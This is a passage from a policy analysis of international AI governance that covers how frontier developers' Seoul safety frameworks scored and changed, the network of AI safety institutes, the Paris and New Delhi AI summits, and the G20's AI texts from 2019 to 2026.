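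Thresholds, the subject of clause II, were among the weakest parts. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying the capability level that would trigger stronger safeguards. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to a would-be attacker counts as meaningful. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is a full model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

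Some companies defined the harm they wanted to avoid. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated what probability of such harm it would accept, so its managers can decide at each release what counts as "intolerable" risk.

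The safeguards had the same problem. No company promised, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's restrictions would succeed. Measures against loss of control were especially weak, with a median score of 6%, and companies mostly described research they intended to do. This may be honest, since nobody yet knows how to prevent loss of control, but ministers at Seoul had named it as one of their two main concerns.

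Companies also kept some discretion over whether to stop under clause IV. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest for their commitments to stop, at only 50% each. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in serious cases. The final decision usually rests with senior executives. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing on internal audit.

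Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a short framework could earn a careful company a low score, while good lawyers could help a careless company score well. xAI illustrates the second problem. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, despite having promised to share such results.

### How the frameworks have changed since Paris

Several companies have weakened their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August, it said that it "may" do some of these things. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

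Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 defined one threshold as AI that accelerated AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for its changes. Making them without one breached the Seoul text, which allowed companies to change their approach only if they gave public reasons.

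Anthropic's case is harder to judge, because the company followed the Seoul rule on transparency but gave up much of what clause IV had asked for. METR's *Published company policies* shows that its framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and it explained the decision at length. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

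The main argument for these changes is that if one developer stops and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous model from a less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage in this way. But if every company measures its risk against its competitors' behaviour, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs. Clause IV avoided this problem by making no exception for what competitors do.

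Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said that they would support a slowdown or pause if the leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, verifiably stopped at the same time. They have not defined what would start or end such a pause. The condition is convenient for a company that does not expect it to be met, but companies cannot arrange a simultaneous, verified stop by themselves, and a forum of governments might be able to.

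Other changes have strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The second version of Meta's framework, from April 2026, describes threats in more detail and includes loss of control. Anthropic has published a separate compliance document that defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

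Much of this work coincided with new legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the AI Office a framework.

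These laws have given the Seoul idea some of the force it lacked, though unevenly. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed the code but still has no public framework, and supplying one to the AI Office, as the code requires, does not by itself make it public. It is also unclear what would violate California's law. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to keep them vague, unless the law says how precise they must be.

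The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu signed a parallel set of AI safety commitments, published in 2024 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Signatories promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and to run regular security tests. None of the three has published its own framework, although Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments, which required one.

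### The network of AI safety institutes

The third government text from Seoul dealt with the public institutes that test models. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network of these institutes. They listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together, but they did not require any institute to share anything.

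In September 2024, Belfield listed the network's members as the eleven Seoul signatories. But when the network began work in San Francisco that November, its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had no separate seats.

The institutes have used their joint tests mainly to work out how to test. They began with a pilot on one of Meta's Llama models. In a later exercise, led by Singapore, they ran the same safety tests on two downloadable models in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers. A government that relied on English-language results could therefore misjudge how a model would behave for its own citizens. This work is useful and would be hard for one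 institute to do alone, but it falls far short of a joint decision on whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

In December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. The new name describes the joint tests quite accurately and makes the network easier to defend in governments that now associate "safety" with regulation.

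China has never been a member of the network. Belfield noted that the Chinese leadership had committed to creating a national institute, and several Chinese bodies now do this kind of work, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its head, Zeng Yi, co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The report describes the network as an American initiative and recommends a global system centred on the United Nations instead.

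The two sides are closer on the technical work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for safety tests that are comparable across countries and for ways to check and track whether developers keep their commitments. Two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the Seoul frameworks contributed to it. The report also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments inside and outside the network therefore share some of the same gaps, but they have no common body where they can compare results.

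### Did the Paris deadline work?

The promise companies made in Seoul is the best available test of Velasco and colleagues' view that regular summits help secure firm commitments, because it specified what the companies had to produce and by when.

The publication dates suggest that the Seoul promise and its deadline led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit opened, so neither the promise nor the deadline can explain those three. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven had published by March 2025. Six of the seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) did so in February, the month of the Paris summit. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished similar documents in the same month by chance.

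But nearly half of the companies that still had work to do missed the deadline. They faced no visible consequences, and some remained welcome partners of the governments to which they had made the promise. One of them, Mistral, is based in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

The deadline also had little influence on the quality of the frameworks. A company could meet it with a vague document, and xAI met it with a draft. After the summit, the number of frameworks stopped growing and several companies weakened theirs. Companies improved their frameworks in 2026, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. This suggests that companies respond to both voluntary and legal deadlines but revise more thoroughly when a regulator will read the result.

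Governments had set themselves the same deadline for proposals on common thresholds, but had much less success. A company could write its framework alone, while common thresholds required 27 countries and the EU to agree on how much danger was too much. The Seoul texts also named no official or institution to prepare a draft between the two summits.

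## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the move away from safety

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi a year later. At both summits governments talked mainly about investment, access to AI and its benefits. Participation also grew, from the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration to the 90 that endorsed the one from New Delhi.

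### What France planned

France co-chaired its summit with India. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for a wide range of users, AI that does less damage to the environment, and global governance that is both effective and inclusive. The organisers divided the work into five streams, whose aims appear in Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a law firm's briefing:

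- **Public interest AI:** build open infrastructure that brings social, economic and environmental benefits.
- **Future of work:** discuss how AI can raise both productivity and well-being.
- **Innovation and culture:** support innovation across the economy, especially in the cultural and creative industries.
- **Trust in AI:** strengthen the means of building trust, using a scientific consensus on safety and security.
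- **Global AI governance:** work out an effective framework for international cooperation.

Safety had been almost the whole agenda at Bletchley, but now it was covered mainly in the fourth stream. The preparations were also much more open. More than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in contact groups that began meeting in the summer of 2024, and a steering committee included about 30 countries and international institutions.

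More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The large guest list made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest in its AI industry.

People discussed the dangers of frontier AI largely at the roughly 100 side events, several of which dealt with loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who had published the first full International AI Safety Report a week earlier, spoke at many of them. On the main stage, the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments talked about innovation and launched products. CSIS reports that none presented its safety framework there, although the summit was the deadline for publishing one. Governments apparently did not publicly question companies about the frameworks at the summit either.

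### The Paris statement and its signatories

The signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better-coordinated international governance. They announced a platform for public interest AI, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time.

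The full text of the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has a paragraph in which the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". CSIS therefore exaggerated slightly when it concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories did not ask whether companies had kept those commitments, and they set no new dates. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the one to "information integrity", meaning roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the common thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul.

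Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while news reports gave totals of 60 or 61. The French presidency's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which may explain some of the discrepancy. It also lists international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, and private organisations such as Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose head had criticised the Bletchley summit's agenda.

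Thirteen of the G20's 19 member countries signed, including China, which had not joined the Seoul texts. Argentina, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The United States declined to explain its refusal to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions similar reports of American objections to the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable".

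Britain complained that the statement did too little. A government spokesperson told the press that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated this explanation five months later. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

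In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to find anything in the declaration with which the government disagreed. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought Britain's refusal to sign put its reputation for AI safety at risk. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington.

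Britain said it rejected the Paris statement partly because it was too vague on security. That reason is harder to accept now that Britain has endorsed the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, which has nothing on national security and less on global governance than the Paris statement. The United States, which had not endorsed the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi text too, so Britain no longer had to choose between Washington and the other participants. This does not prove that Britain followed the American lead in Paris, and ministers may have cared less about a weaker text.

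### The American vice-president's speech

JD Vance, the US vice-president, used his first major speech abroad to reject the summits' original purpose. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the other leaders that he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity." He then said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to be free from ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure workers benefited.

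In arguing against regulation, Vance said that the EU's privacy law imposed heavy legal costs on small firms and that some had blocked European users to avoid them. He accused the EU of using its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to police opinions. He warned governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. He also argued that countries would succeed in AI by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

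The warning about dominant companies has some basis, since the largest developers do help to shape safety rules. One response is to regulate only those developers. Belfield describes a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model receives extra scrutiny. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10^26 operations, and governments intended to raise it over time so that it would cover only a few systems. Start-ups and students, whom Vance said he wanted to protect, would have been far below it. However, such a rule depends on computing power remaining a good guide to danger.

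Vance left some room for cooperation. He asked for international rules that foster AI, and near the end of his speech he conceded that not all safety concerns should be dropped, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). He also accused authoritarian governments of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda against other countries, which is close to what SCSP calls a sovereignty dispute. But Vance proposed working with allies to deny those governments American chips and AI, whereas SCSP wants a forum that includes them.

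President Emmanuel Macron defended regulation at the summit, saying that AI needed rules to progress. But European leaders were closer to Vance's position than the quarrel suggested. Macron stressed optimism and investment in his speech, and Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left, promised to speed up innovation.

### The money and the new bodies

The largest announcements concerned private investment. France said it had secured commitments of more than €109 billion for AI over the next few years. Von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU would contribute €50 billion and "providers, investors and industry" the rest. The initial public money would come from existing programmes. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a €20 billion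 fund for AI gigafactories, large computing sites for training the most complex models.

Progress on the French investments is hard to judge. The French government (2026) reported in January that data-centre projects were gradually taking shape. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, the French MP Valentin contrasted the €109 billion announcement with the national audit court's criticism of the country's AI strategy. Even if every data centre opens, nobody can say how many the companies would have built without the summit.

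Two new bodies came closer to what a forum can usefully create. The first is Current AI, a non-profit that funds open datasets, tools and models in the public interest. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), announced $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. France contributed €100 million. The Paris statement lists nine founding countries for a related platform: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

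By the summer of 2026, Current AI had commitments of a little over $400 million, about the same as at its launch, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports that Current AI's first grants totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools for auditing AI systems. Current AI had also worked with the Indian government on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Progress has been slow, but most promises in the Paris statement have had less follow-through.

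The second body is the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, led by France and two UN agencies. According to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, the coalition began with 91 members, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, and wants AI's environmental effects to receive as much international attention as AI security and ethics. Signatories of the main statement avoided substantial environmental commitments.

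### The New Delhi Declaration

The fourth summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the Global South, a common name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Indian government wanted agreement on how to advance AI in an inclusive and responsible way, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). It organised the agenda around seven "chakras", or pillars:

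- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning skills and training
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, including energy use

When the summit closed, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

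The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China had not endorsed the same summit text since Bletchley. Sixteen of the G20's 19 member countries endorsed it, more than at any other summit in the series. The exceptions were Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye.

The wording helps explain how India managed this. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and under most pillars governments "take note of" or "recognise" a new initiative without promising to join or fund it. These initiatives include the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a non-binding framework for giving countries affordable access to basic AI resources, and the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. They also include a network of scientific institutions, a platform for sharing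 successful uses of AI, and guidance on retraining workers.

India also avoided the words that had reportedly kept the United States out of the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration does not use "inclusive", "transparent" or "sustainable", and it does not mention diversity or human rights. Governments supported "energy efficient" systems, which save money and reduce emissions, instead of environmental sustainability. They promised to respect national sovereignty and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. The American government could accept all of this without changing its policy. No public proof exists that India made these choices to win American support, but they would have been sensible for a host that wanted it.

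The declaration does not address frontier risk, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. Governments agreed that it remained important to understand the "potential security aspects" of AI, but did not specify which aspects. They did not mention the new edition of the International AI Safety Report or the companies' Seoul commitments.

The company pledges that drew most attention in New Delhi were financial. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX. Nolan (2026) put the figure at $200 billion in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Vaishnaw also presented the agreement on access as an achievement, telling reporters that everyone had accepted the principle of making AI available to all of society, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt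 New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

### The four summits compared

| Summit | Host's main aim | Endorsers of the government texts | Catastrophic risk | Dated obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Shared understanding of frontier AI risks | 28 countries and the EU, with New Zealand joining later | Named directly | Governments to meet again in 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Ministers described "severe" risks from weapons and loss of oversight | Companies to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit |
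| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | Sustainable AI in the public interest, and investment | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Not mentioned | None |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Not mentioned | None |

As the number of endorsers grew, the texts committed them to less. But a larger group need not agree on less. At Seoul, the ministers' statement was more specific about severe risks than the leaders' declaration, and more than twice as many countries accepted it.

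### Why the agenda changed

The move away from safety seems to have begun before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, although many accounts start there. The leaders at Seoul had put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in May 2024, and France's contact groups were already meeting that summer, before the American election. The new administration did not set the French agenda, but it refused to sign the Paris statement and made a dismissive attitude to safety respectable among governments.

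The hosts' own interests explain more. France wanted to present itself as Europe's leader in AI. It had 600 AI start-ups and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres, and its organisers hoped the summit would bring investment to Europe, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). It is awkward for a government to question companies about the dangers of their products while asking them for billions of euros. India also advertised its investment totals, and it gained standing from the summit. EnterpriseAM's *New Delhi Declaration* described the country as a "convening power" in global AI governance. Britain had also sought prestige in 2023, when it hoped to lead on safety.

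The hosts were free to follow these interests because no permanent staff or agreed programme carried over from one summit to the next. In 2024, Belfield expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate national testing of frontier models. The summits took place at roughly those intervals, but each host could choose a different subject.

Commercial competition strengthened the hosts' incentives. A month before Paris, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that anyone could download, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%, as DW reported. Other countries could take this as evidence that the United States had not already won. Von der Leyen told the summit that "global leadership is still up for grabs". Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and China were already in dispute over advanced chips when both accepted the Bletchley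 Declaration. But it made caution look like a greater disadvantage, particularly to governments that thought they were behind.

Developing countries had their own demands. A government has good reason to put access to AI before the risks of systems built elsewhere if leading models handle its citizens' languages badly and its universities cannot afford the chips. Developing countries were also better represented at the later summits. Three African countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text.

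This explains why the summits took up access and skills, but it hardly explains why they dropped catastrophic risk. The African governments at Bletchley had accepted the declaration's language on catastrophic harm, and Kenya later helped to found the network of AI safety institutes. A country that imports its AI depends on tests done by others, so it may need an international agreement on those tests more than most countries do. The hosts could have added poorer countries' demands and kept the work on frontier risk, so they are mainly responsible for dropping it, along with the powerful governments that were happy to have it dropped.

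### Did the series lose its purpose?

Critics of the later summits think governments abandoned the one subject that had justified a new series. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it found extremely vague, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS, civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed, because leaders had become less interested in controlling frontier models even as the models' capabilities and risks grew. Some European officials considered asking for an end to the series so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments at the United Nations and elsewhere. In *AI Action Summit*, a report for an Indian environmental magazine, Krishnamurthy (2025) also wrote that discussion of AI risks had been sidelined.

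Their case has become stronger since. The summits gave up what distinguished them when they turned to development, jobs and digital access. Many other bodies already discussed those subjects in 2025, but hardly any brought governments and frontier developers together to talk about severe risks.

Defenders of the shift begin with who was absent from Bletchley in 2023. An article published by eTrade for all acknowledges that the Paris statement was modest and that the missing signatures looked like a diplomatic failure, but judges the summit a success because it corrected Bletchley's concentration on risk and brought innovation and the public good into the debate. Bletchley's critics had asked for much of this, and the Paris summit had a separate stream on the future of work. A small group of rich countries also has a weak claim to set rules for everyone else.

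Some of the approval came from people who wanted less regulation in general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the break with earlier summits, which he considered pessimistic (R Street Institute, *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's change of emphasis "much-needed". The Chamber's members would gain from lighter rules, so its praise is weak evidence that the change was good for anyone else. The case for less regulation also has little to do with giving poorer countries a voice.

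The defenders are right about participation. A forum of 90 governments can represent far more of the world than one of 28, and it is difficult for a host to persuade the United States and China to endorse the same text. But legitimacy matters most when a forum makes decisions that some members dislike, and the New Delhi summit made almost none. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, which is impressive diplomacy but also indicates how little the text required of them.

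Critics of the move away from safety can make the early summits sound more effective than they were. The most useful thing governments did at those summits was set a deadline for companies, and neither France nor India set another when they hosted. France returned to safety in November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but outside the summit series and with only six countries. The next full summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

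## What the G20 has done about AI, from 2019 to 2026

The G20 adopted its first text on AI in 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit. Its members have since promised to discuss international governance of AI and, in September 2026, agreed on objectives for training workers to use AI. They have never set up a procedure for managing the risks of frontier AI.

### The AI Principles of 2019

When leaders met in Buenos Aires in 2018, they treated new technology mainly as a question of jobs. The following June, under Japan's presidency, ministers for trade and the digital economy attached the G20 AI Principles to their joint statement, and leaders endorsed them at the Osaka summit. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, list the five principles as follows:

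- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Ministers took the principles from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted a month earlier. China, India and Russia do not belong to the OECD, so the G20's main contribution was to bring them into the agreement. Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even if people misuse them in foreseeable ways. That could cover much of what later worried governments at Bletchley. But the principles are not binding, and nobody is responsible for deciding what counts as an unreasonable risk.

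The same annex encourages governments to consider investing in AI research and to cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy (Annex "G20 AI Principles")*. Ministers only acknowledged this advice.

Under Saudi Arabia's presidency in 2020, the G20 compiled examples of national policies that put the principles into practice. Under Italy's presidency in 2021, it compiled examples of ways to help small firms adopt AI. These collections might be useful to an official drafting a national strategy, but they did not commit any government to follow the examples.

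### The 2023 promise and its perfect score

India held the G20 presidency in 2023. At the New Delhi summit that September, two months before Bletchley, leaders promised to work together "to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". They aimed to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. They named safety, human oversight, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that took account of risks.

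The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, checks each year whether members have kept a selection of their promises. It chose nine from the New Delhi summit, including the one on AI, and looked at what members did between 11 September 2023 and 10 October 2024. A member could receive one of three scores:

| Score | What the member had done |
|---|---|
| +1 | Promoted international cooperation on AI and furthered discussions on its international governance |
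| 0 | Promoted cooperation, but not discussions on governance |
| −1 | Neither |

All 19 member countries and the EU scored +1, for an average of 100%. The African Union, which had only just joined, was not in the table.

This result reflects how little the promise required. Raina and Batra explain that a member could meet the part on cooperation by affirming it verbally, without starting anything new. To meet the part on governance, it had to take some action directed at international norms, rules or standards for AI.

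Argentina's entry, for example, lists a seminar on AI and web accessibility that the country helped organise, a regional conference it held on AI and digital sovereignty, and its membership of a group of countries supporting the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. The entry also cites a resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Every G20 country belongs to the UN, so a resolution adopted this way cannot be used to distinguish active governments from passive ones.

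Members could have done all of these things without the G20, and because the period also included the Bletchley and Seoul summits, most probably would have done them without making the promise. Bradlow's finding that countries usually carry out most of what they agree in the G20 is therefore only mildly encouraging for AI. A high score for talking about governance does not show whether the same governments would, for example, report a dangerous incident to one another.

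### Brazil and South Africa

Under Brazil's presidency in 2024, the G20's digital economy ministers agreed on a declaration in Maceió. They discussed AI alongside internet access, digital public services and the reliability of online information, and mainly considered how AI could support development and reduce inequality. Governments had promised a year earlier to keep discussing international governance of AI, but the ministers did not create a body for those discussions.

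South Africa came closer to giving AI its own place in the G20's work. During its 2025 presidency, it ran a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, which met in Cape Town at the end of September. The outcome document, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), is a chair's statement, which the other members did not have to accept.

Much of the statement concerns what developing countries need to build and use AI. The task force acknowledged an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for the G20 and the African Union to cooperate on computing power, training and datasets. It also welcomed a facility at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to help governments write AI policies.

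Two passages concern risk. Some members took part in a workshop on cheap, convincing deepfakes, where they discussed how to detect them and how AI developers and social media platforms could label them. The meeting also affirmed that each jurisdiction is entitled to regulate AI in accordance with international law. Because this second passage protects both governments that want strict rules and those that want none, it is easy to accept but does little to bring national rules closer together.

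The four priorities for the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November did not include AI. *Prospects for the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) lists them as disaster resilience, the debts of poor countries, finance for the energy transition, and critical minerals.

The United States boycotted the summit, but the others adopted a leaders' declaration anyway. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, took this as confirmation that a member cannot veto the G20's work by staying away. The leaders of Argentina, China, Mexico and Russia did not attend either. But in a companion piece, James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting had accomplished nothing of substance.

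For AI, the absence of the United States mattered more than the total number of absences. Most of the leading developers are American, so a G20 text without the United States leaves out the government best placed to compel them to act.

### The American presidency of 2026

By 2025 the G20 had grown to 22 working groups and three task forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). The United States took the chair a week after the Johannesburg summit and kept only four working groups. Brookings' *America's G20 opportunity* (2026) explains that three of them match the presidency's themes of limiting regulatory burdens, securing affordable energy and pioneering new technologies, while the fourth seeks agreement on trade. None of the four replaced South Africa's task force on AI.

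There were good arguments for a shorter agenda. Brookings thinks the G20's expansion came at the expense of focus and effectiveness, and Sidiropoulos reports that the G20 reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed its first 20 years of summits. The presidency kept AI on the agenda when it cut climate change and development, but it treated AI as a source of growth, and its first theme was to reduce regulation.

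President Trump said he had excluded South Africa because it had refused to hand over the presidency to a US embassy representative at the end of the Johannesburg summit (Fortune, 2025). South Africa considered the choice of a local embassy official an insult and held the handover later at its foreign ministry.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave further reasons in *America Welcomes a New G20* (Rubio, 2025). He accused South Africa of ignoring American objections to joint texts, blocking American contributions and exposing the identities of US negotiators. He also attacked its domestic policies and said that Poland had one of the world's 20 largest economies and South Africa no longer did.

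Whether or not these complaints are justified, the exclusion sets a precedent. If members of an AI risk body needed an invitation from the host, the body could lose a member over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. A White House official had said that the United States, the host, would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Canada said its delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

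The ministers present, including those from China and Russia, agreed on everything they published. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 nations had endorsed the framework. South Africa is very unlikely to have done so, because the United States had shut it out of the year's meetings, and the texts refer to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

Their main statement has six parts, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists as policy frameworks that favour innovation, technology for prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains. The first part rests on a separate document, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), in which ministers set out how governments should treat a new technology from early research to widespread use. Three of these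 principles matter most for AI regulation:

- Governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they fit.
- They should limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address.
- When they consider a rule, they should count the cost of delaying or forgoing a useful technology.

Ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The published text does not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, said that the principles do. It is unclear whether the Americans gave up a stronger clause in the negotiations or never proposed one in writing.

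Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that national governments cite G20 language when they act at home, and that it is harder to undo than a speech. If ministers had agreed to a sentence against new bodies, it would have been a serious obstacle to any later proposal for a forum like FAIRR. The sentence they agreed on is milder, and a forum that left all rules to national regulators could claim to respect it.

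The passages on AI models contain almost nothing about danger. Ministers affirmed that consumers would decide, through free competition, which models best met their needs. They encouraged members to promote access to "secure and trustworthy" models, although the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. They also supported "measurement science for AI", which could include the kind of testing the AI safety institutes do, but they did not mention the institutes or specify what to measure.

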